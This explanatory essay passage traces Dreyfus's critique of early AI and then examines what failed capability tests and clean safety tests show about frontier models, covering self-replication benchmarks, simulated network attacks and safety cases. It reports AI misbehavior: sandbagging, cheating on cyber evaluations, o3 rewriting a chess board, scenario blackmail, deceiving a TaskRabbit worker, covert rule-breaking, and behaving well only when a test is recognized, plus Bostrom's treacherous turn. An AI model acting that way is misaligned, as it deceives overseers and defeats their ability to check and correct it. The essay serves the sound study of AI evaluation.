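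Papert also thought that Dreyfus had ignored the size of computers. Even if the programs had failed because their machines could not handle the tasks, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. This was a good objection, and later hardware went well beyond Papert's numbers. The fastest computer of 1965, the CDC 6600, performed about three million arithmetic operations a second. A single AI training chip from the early 2020s performs about 10¹⁵ a second at lower precision, roughly 300 million times as many.

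Dreyfus had contrasted chess with checkers, which a program by Arthur Samuel already played well enough to beat a former Connecticut champion. He claimed that a computer could explore all the possibilities in checkers to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. At 7 moves a turn, looking twenty moves ahead produces

7²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶

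sequences, which no computer of the time could have examined. Samuel's program must therefore have succeeded for some other reason, and Dreyfus's explanation of why checkers was feasible and chess was not fell apart.

Papert's reply to the horse race example was that people overlook relevant facts too. A bettor who doesn't know about the goldenrod will lose his money just as a computer would. If intelligence required never missing a relevant fact, no person would be intelligent either.

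The most famous part of the reply concerns a chess game that Papert arranged between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with his remark that no program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. Read literally, the sentence supports him. But he had used the weakness of those programs as evidence that computers were near their limit, and Greenblatt's program was evidence against that. Papert argued that if the program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus had been wrong about chess. If it didn't, then the limit Dreyfus claimed was above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people weren't deluding themselves.

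Papert made his own comparison with a hopeless search. He wrote that whether a practical program could play perfect chess was an unsolved mathematical question, and that anyone who tried to answer it from general philosophy belonged with the circle-squarers and the inventors of perpetual-motion machines. Dreyfus was arguing that something was impossible, while those people had insisted that impossible things could be done, but Papert objected that all of them ignored the mathematics.

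He was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He said AI had matured like aviation, where engineers had moved from building whole aircraft to solving specialized problems, and that outsiders mistook this for a standstill. In 1967 his colleague Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. By 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems scientists had ever taken on.

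### A narrower verdict in 1992

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) quoted Minsky's change of mind as part of the evidence that his own view had been right. By then other researchers agreed that the field was in trouble. Douglas Lenat, who was trying to write down the millions of facts that make up common sense, had described AI's first two decades as "humblingly slow progress". Dreyfus declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed, but he added, "This failure does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible". He explained that nobody had proved it impossible, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

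Dreyfus used the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea of a degenerating research program instead of declaring AI impossible. A research program degenerates when an approach that worked in a small area keeps running into problems that resist it, and researchers leave as soon as they have something better. Calling a program degenerating is a judgment about where to put one's effort, and a record of failure can support that judgment much more easily than a claim about what is possible.

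Newell and Simon had defended their approach with a version of the argument from missing alternatives. They said the main evidence for the approach was negative, since nobody had a specific rival theory of how intelligent behavior could come about. But a rival had existed since the late 1950s, when Frank Rosenblatt began to work on neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple units with connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure compares the network's answers with examples and repeatedly changes the connections to reduce the errors, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Rosenblatt's work does not appear in the bibliography of Dreyfus's 1965 paper either.

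By 1992 many researchers had taken up neural networks, and Dreyfus welcomed them as a plausible alternative to rules. The networks were simulated on ordinary digital computers, but he didn't treat this as a problem because he now defined the failed approach by its use of facts and rules, not by the type of machine as he had before.

But Dreyfus did not expect the networks to succeed. He wrote that the approach was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail", because there was no reason to expect a network to generalize from its examples as a person would. He preferred systems that learn from the results of their own actions, but thought substantial progress toward brain-like AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The brain, with its hundreds of trillions of connections, could store far more experience than any computer he could foresee.

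### What happened to the predictions

None of Simon's predictions had come true by 1967. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years late. It examined some 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its programmers had mostly worked out with chess experts. Dreyfus had called this kind of search "counting out" and thought it could never be enough in chess. In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years, also by searching through exact symbols. The old approach worked in these areas once people had refined it and had fast enough machines.

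Lenat worked on his collection of common-sense facts until his death in 2023, but it never gave a computer general common sense. The breakthrough in language came from neural networks. Today's language models are networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous numbers of examples, and they easily work out which kind of pen can hold a toy box. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a language model, GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona. When asked which was the human, they chose the model 73 percent of the time. That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language-based system had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical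 English.

These results also show the flaw in the argument that a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any. Two quantities can depend on each other without contradiction. If x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, starting with both at 0 and recalculating repeatedly gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75 for each, approaching the answer, 2, without settling one before the other. A language model does something loosely similar. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts these lists over many steps using the surrounding words. Every step is exact, but the meaning can stay vague until the context narrows it down. Mathematicians were solving equations by repeated approximation long before 1965, so the flaw could already be seen then.

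### Was Dreyfus refuted or borne out?

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that machines able to do everyday tasks such as handling language "could not be digital computers". The machines that now handle language are digital, so one can say that events refuted what he wrote. His defenders can answer that he was really arguing against the belief that intelligence consists of following explicit rules. Researchers who kept writing rules for language did stall, and others succeeded by changing the method, much as physicists did to make gold.

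Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, call the outcome a partial vindication of Dreyfus. They find his account of the difficulties astonishingly good for 1965, especially for an outsider, and say that he was often right for the right reasons. They think his main error was taking his conclusions to extremes, as when he suggested that computers were close to their limit. When they wrote, the best counterexamples were chess programs, passable translation and IBM's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so the case that he was overconfident is much stronger now. He later said that he had never called AI impossible, but they do not excuse him on that basis.

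A reader of their article objected that Dreyfus predicted failure for nearly everything, so he was bound to be right for a while. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's reasons had also been good. The objection still has some force, because Dreyfus also expected neural networks to fail. A critic's prediction that an approach will fail is very weak evidence if he would have made it whether or not the approach was going to work. Dreyfus's reasons deserve more credit than his forecasts, particularly his explanation of why translation needs context and common sense.

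The defense that Dreyfus meant only rule-based AI fits his 1992 book better than his 1965 paper. It also doesn't justify what he said about chess, where a rule-based search succeeded. If he had said in 1965 that nobody would get a computer to understand everyday language by writing down rules and facts, his verdict would look about as good as Dumas's.

Dreyfus described a way around his conclusion in the 1965 paper. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, or any other physical device, and produce the same behavior without following the rules that Newell and Simon were looking for. He dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. Both reasons were sound at the time, but they depended on what people knew and how fast computers were, and the people who built today's networks did not need the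 brain's equations.

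## What does it show when an AI system fails at a dangerous task?

Dreyfus judged every digital computer by the failures of a few programs. AI developers now use failures to support much narrower claims, such as that a particular model cannot break into a company's network or copy itself onto new computers. If a model really can't do these things, it is safe in those respects no matter who uses it. These tests measure what a system can do when it tries (its capability), but they provide little evidence of what it tends to do when left to act (its propensity).

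### From a feared outcome to a test

Evaluators can't safely find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon by letting it try, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require some of the same abilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose them. Developers first name an unacceptable outcome, such as an AI system stealing a copy of another, more powerful one. A red team, whose members play the attacker, then works out how that could happen. The system might get into the company's servers through the network. Finally, the red team designs a task that any system following this plan would have to be able to do, such as spotting flaws in a login procedure when given the relevant information.

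For cyberattacks, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag challenge. Evaluators set up a program or computer with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the model finds the flag or reaches a limit. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They repeat each challenge several times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

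### The premises of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965. An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case for AI. Clymer and colleagues compare it to explaining that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is an infant. In their version it has six premises:

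- A red team has identified the ways in which the system, or people using it, could cause the outcome if nothing restrained them.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding such ways as the people and systems it is guarding against.
- A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out any of these plans.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of people doing them.
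- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will remain unable for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and whatever people add to it.

Failed tests support only the premise that the system fails the proxy tasks. Developers need other evidence for the other premises, much as chemists needed a theory of atoms before they could say anything about recipes they had not tried.

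*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets. In its main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model passes if it does not raise this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. To set the pass mark, evaluators must know how real non-experts and apprentices score on the same challenges, and few good experiments of this kind exist.

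Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks first, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, points out in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find difficult. A failure on an "easy" task therefore needs to be backed by failures on other tasks before it counts as evidence that a model can't do the hard ones.

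The template also divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which do not. Evaluators can write tests only for the conventional ones. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on developers to watch for them after release, revise the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is more careful than Maxwell's treatment of atoms, because they don't use the model's failures in tests as evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of. They also admit that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

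### Self-replication from 2023 to 2025

One of the first well-known findings that an AI system was unable to do dangerous tasks concerned GPT-4. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that outside testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The testers could not fine-tune the model, and OpenAI noted that the released version was better in some relevant ways than the ones they had tested. The argument that GPT-4 lacked these abilities was therefore incomplete by the standard Clymer and colleagues set a year later.

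AISI later divided self-replication into component tasks, in a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. To replicate, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), get computing power, install itself there, and keep running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time.

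AISI cautions that these are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in reality, where it would need to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of the four stages worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent of the time. The models were also worse at the later stages, installing themselves and keeping access, than at getting money and computing power. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

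RepliBench is better suited to showing that a model can't replicate itself than to showing that it can. AISI explained when it introduced the tests that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do all of them still might not be able to. The 2023 model scored below 5 percent, which was good evidence that it could not replicate. The 2025 models scored above 60 percent, so the tests provide much less evidence that they can't replicate, but they don't show that they can.

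### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's tests of network attacks went further by covering the whole attack. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

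Unlike an alchemist's failed batches, these failures included measurable partial progress. But it is easy to misjudge how close a model is to success, because a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually stops halfway into one that often succeeds. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one mistake ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes about 15 steps on average and finishes 19 percent of its attempts. At 97.5 percent, it completes about 22 steps on average and finishes 44 percent. This is only a rough picture, since the real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, and both Claude models finished less often than it predicts. Opus 4.6 also made only ten full attempts, and by the rule of three, failing all ten is compatible with a success rate of nearly 30 percent.

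Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned in April that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. In May, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### From every attempt failing to every attempt succeeding

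The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a route to success that its designers had planted. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

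Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol was still a fairly capable model, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones. Its failures at Zero Energy may have accurately measured Sol's own ability, but they were no indication that its successor would succeed every time.

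The models' goal was to take control of the computers in the fictional company's research division, and they received no instructions for doing so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

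This success also needs checking, as any claim to have made gold did. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off some Windows security features for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they never had to break in through its outer computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a British cybersecurity official, as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. Despite these limits, the models did take control of the research division, though from a better starting position than AISI had intended, so their success was not a false positive like Miethe's gold.

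The router error shows how the premise about proxy tasks can be wrong. AISI had expected an attacker to get past the outer computers first. If it had tested only that step and a model had failed, it might have concluded that the model could not take over the network. But the designers had accidentally left a way around that step, and people who run real networks often make similar mistakes.

Evaluators have to watch for other false positives. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by cheating has not necessarily shown that it can do the task.

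### Why a failure may understate what a model can do

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and training to get the best performance out of a model. When elicitation is poor, a model can fail at a task it is able to do.

AISI measured part of this gap in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. It compared the strongest model of each period in a simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The difference was greatest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. The newest model in a simple scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold, so evaluators who used only the simple scaffold would have underestimated what people could already do with an older model. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI can't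 tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference. The comparison covers only programming, so the gap for cyberattacks could be larger or smaller.

A small token budget can have the same effect. In its shorter cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results from different years. Six of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so any failures on that task had come from the budget. For The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the models' results were still improving when the tokens ran out. The Decoder reports that such a run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, so many criminals could afford far more tokens than the test allowed.

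Fine-tuning is meant to reveal abilities that prompts miss, but it doesn't always work. Clymer and colleagues note that there may be too few examples, or that the model could do the task differently from the people who demonstrated it. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile government might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Evaluators often can't fine-tune at all. AISI says that it frequently lacks the access to do so, doesn't use the largest possible budgets, and doesn't always build special scaffolds. By its own account, it may be underestimating what the models can do, so many of its recorded failures don't meet the fine-tuning condition in the inability argument.

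A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and evaluators might not detect it even with better prompts and tools.

### What a well-run failure supports

Evaluators can reduce most of these problems by fine-tuning the model, giving it better tools, and raising the budget until more tokens stop helping. If the model still fails by a wide margin, there is good evidence that it cannot do the task. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the task. A model that can't exploit a simple, well-known flaw even with hints is much further from being able to attack a bank than one that fails only at the last stage. Their example of a safe margin is GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page. They judge that an inability argument could be strong enough to justify a release without any other argument.

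The GPT-4 finding holds up reasonably well on this view. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but nobody seems to have shown that it could replicate itself, even with the better scaffolds built since. Like Dumas's claim about chemists and metals, the finding covered only particular means, here one model and the tools of its day. It would have been a mistake to conclude from it that language models in general cannot replicate.

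How long such a verdict lasts is harder to say, and a wide margin can be misleading. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80 percent reliability. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, or 75 times as long. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could manage was doubling every 4.7 months. It takes a little over six doublings to multiply by 75, so someone could have calculated

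log₂(75) × 4.7 ≈ 29 months

and expected models to manage the attack in early 2028. Mythos Preview first did it in April 2026. The calculation compares unlike things, since the 16 minutes came from short tasks with a small budget and a high standard of reliability, while Mythos Preview had 40 times the budget and succeeded in 3 attempts out of 10. AISI did not make this forecast and warns that its trend is not a prediction. But an attacker doesn't need 80 percent reliability either, and a developer who used the trend to decide when to test again would have waited far too long.

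The assumption that an AI system will remain unable to do a dangerous task is weakest for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot control what people add to them. In AISI's 2026 tests, such models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability.

For these reasons, a safety case needs regular renewal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that people maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Clymer and colleagues would tie each verdict to a fixed period of use, after which the developer has to make the case again. They also expect inability arguments to stop working eventually, because a system able to do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats inability as a basis for early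 safety cases and expects developers to need other arguments later.

### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI reached that point with cyberattacks in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules first published in December 2023, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The two levels relevant here are High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

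OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of the company's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level, so OpenAI was in effect still claiming that they could not do what the Critical level describes.

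On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then still in development. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked these capabilities, though nobody had yet established that it had them. While the answer was still unknown, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

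"Cannot rule out" is a useful standard when evidence has removed the safety margin that the inability argument depended on. OpenAI had evidence of this kind, because Astra had done well in preliminary tests and, apart from the tests, experts shared the concern. If the phrase meant only that no proof of impossibility existed, it would apply to every model and be useless as a standard. Dreyfus mocked that kind of reasoning in his parody of the alchemist who sees no insurmountable hurdle.

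Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could hardly have memorized. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and these were only two, so the classification involved some extrapolation.

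AISI's later results with Zero Energy fit both of OpenAI's classifications. Sol, which OpenAI classified as High, never solved it, while Astra, classified as Critical, solved it in every run that finished. These results only partly support the classifications, because Zero Energy was a simulation without human defenders.

OpenAI could no longer justify releasing Astra by pointing to what the model could not do, so it relied on safeguards. It limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, added monitoring to stop unauthorized actions, and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

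## What does it show when dangerous behavior has not been seen?

Once a model such as Astra can carry out a serious cyberattack, people also need to know its propensity, in this case whether it would ever attack without being asked. To judge this, they look at how AI systems have behaved so far. Until recently, most of that record was reassuring. Models had answered billions of questions, and outside staged experiments they had shown little sign of dangerous agentic behavior, meaning harmful, unauthorized action taken over several steps toward a goal. Many people concluded that the worry about such behavior was speculative.

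### The case for calling the worry speculative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In this scenario, an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend. By "speculative" they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that more observation or research could settle it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined by its course, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

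Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the record so far is some evidence of safety, because organizations try out a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the inside of a model, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding defenses outside the model. If bad tendencies usually show up early and in small ways, a long record without serious harm is good evidence that the systems in use are safe.

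*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), argues that most experiments said to have caught AI models scheming show much less than people think. It compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took this as evidence that she could combine words. But the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

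Some well-known stories about AI have similar problems. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of sandbagging, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after learning of his affair, but the researchers had written the scenario to put strong pressure on the model and rule out other ways of reaching its goal. Such a demonstration can resemble Miethe's false discovery in the 1920s, when the gold he found had been in his materials from the start.

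In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes ignores the second. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues propose testing whether a model is just as inconsistent when it is told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better. If it is, the result is frightening only because of the scenario the researchers chose.

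These criticisms are stronger against claims about how often models scheme than against the claim that they can, since one clear case is enough to show that. Summerfield and colleagues accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games against a powerful chess program. Showing that the evidence for a behavior is poor doesn't provide evidence against it, and they say explicitly that they are not calling scheming impossible or even unlikely.

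The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Each measurement of YR4 helped because the rock and its orbit stayed the same, but AI developers keep replacing their models and giving them new tools, so a good record becomes partly outdated with every release. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects treating speculative risks as a separate, lower-priority category. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to monitor how AI systems fail, which would help whichever side is right.

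### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test episodes and sees no harmful act. By the rule of three, the model could still commit one in up to 3 of every 10,000 uses. If people then use it 100 million times, this allows up to

100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000

harmful acts. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the tests would also miss much lower rates that still matter. If the model does harm once in a million uses, there is a 99 percent chance that 10,000 tests will show nothing, and people should still expect about 100 harmful acts in 100 million uses. To bring the upper limit down to one act, the developer would need 300 million clean episodes.

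The record of real use is much larger than any test, but people check very little of it. A billion uses without a known incident would limit the rate of harmful acts to 3 in a billion if people noticed every one. If they noticed only one in a thousand, the limit would rise to 3 in a million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small sample of prompts. A test usually records only whether a model misbehaved in response to a prompt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead estimate the probability that a given prompt will produce the behavior, because a prompt that has never produced it may still do so once in ten thousand tries. They then use the riskiest prompts in the sample to estimate how much riskier the worst prompt in a larger sample would be.

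Let Q(n) be the probability for the riskiest prompt that one would typically find among n prompts. They found that, for large n, it roughly follows the law

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third each time, the next two exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then work about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen only failures could therefore still predict trouble.

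The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

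They also tried to forecast misaligned actions, which are closer to propensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The researchers wrote 100,000 versions of its background instructions, which assigned it ordinary work in areas such as sales or medicine. They took small samples in which no version made the model prefer the harmful answer, and used them to predict what share of the full set would. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

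Choosing an answer in a quiz is very different from acting on it, and the forecasts never covered a set more than a thousand times larger than the sample. The test prompts and the "real" prompts also came from the same source. If a model behaves badly only in situations the tests never include, its answers to the test prompts may not reveal this. A larger sample of the same prompts would not help, just as alchemists could not learn about untried methods by running more furnace trials.

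### When good behavior is what a dangerous system would show

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case in which an AI system has goals that conflict with those of its makers and understands that they can shut it down or retrain it. While it is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate. It acts on its own goals only when it has become too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Before the turn, a friendly system and a patient hostile one would behave the same way, so people can't tell from good behavior which one they have.

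Clean tests would still rule out less careful systems. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.90 that a model is safe, 0.08 that it misbehaves openly in one of every thousand episodes, and 0.02 that it misbehaves only when it cannot be stopped. After 10,000 clean episodes, the second possibility has practically disappeared, since the chance of such a run would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. The probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10 percent to

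0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 2.2 percent

and further tests of the same kind will not lower it. These starting numbers are invented, and Bostrom's argument provides no reason to prefer 0.02 to a much smaller number. It shows that a particular kind of system would pass the tests, without showing that anyone has built one. Such a system would need lasting goals of its own, a good understanding of its situation, and the ability to hide those goals without slipping up.

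Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a broader account of the difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes. He wishes AI could be tested like cars, where a crash test gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash. One obstacle is that training a model to deceive less may only teach it to deceive better. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while other riders failed drug tests, and whose doping investigators established only years later. Another obstacle is that people can't learn how a system would behave with power over them by watching it while they have power over it, as King Lear tried to do with his daughters.

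Karnofsky also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed some of its engines to switch on emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found out partly by testing cars on the road. The equivalent test for AI, which nobody should run, would be to give a system a real chance to take control and see whether it did.

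People may learn little about later AI systems even by testing current ones well. In 2022, Karnofsky compared studying the models of the time to studying human medicine with laboratory mice, and thought that systems far more capable than people would be even less predictable. He also thought that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to show behavior such as deception and manipulation. Researchers can now study much more of this behavior, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that research would reduce the uncertainty. But a model that is advanced enough to deceive people may also be able to recognize when they are testing it.

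### Models that recognize a test

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." It matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would seem safer to its developers than it is.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, published results on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information a user needs. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers changed this reasoning to describe the situation as a test, and more often when they changed it to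 describe the situation as real. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognizing the test, though nobody could say exactly how much.

Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released later that month. In an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of conversations. That figure is only a lower limit on how often signs of a test affected the model, because a model can respond to such signs without mentioning them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that it was being tested, misbehavior became somewhat more common.

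Clean tests are weaker evidence when a model can recognize that it is being tested, just as they are when harmful behavior is unlikely to be detected. If a model recognizes nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those, 10,000 clean episodes count as only 1,000, and the possible number of harmful acts in 100 million uses rises from 30,000 to 300,000. If it recognizes every test, the clean episodes provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

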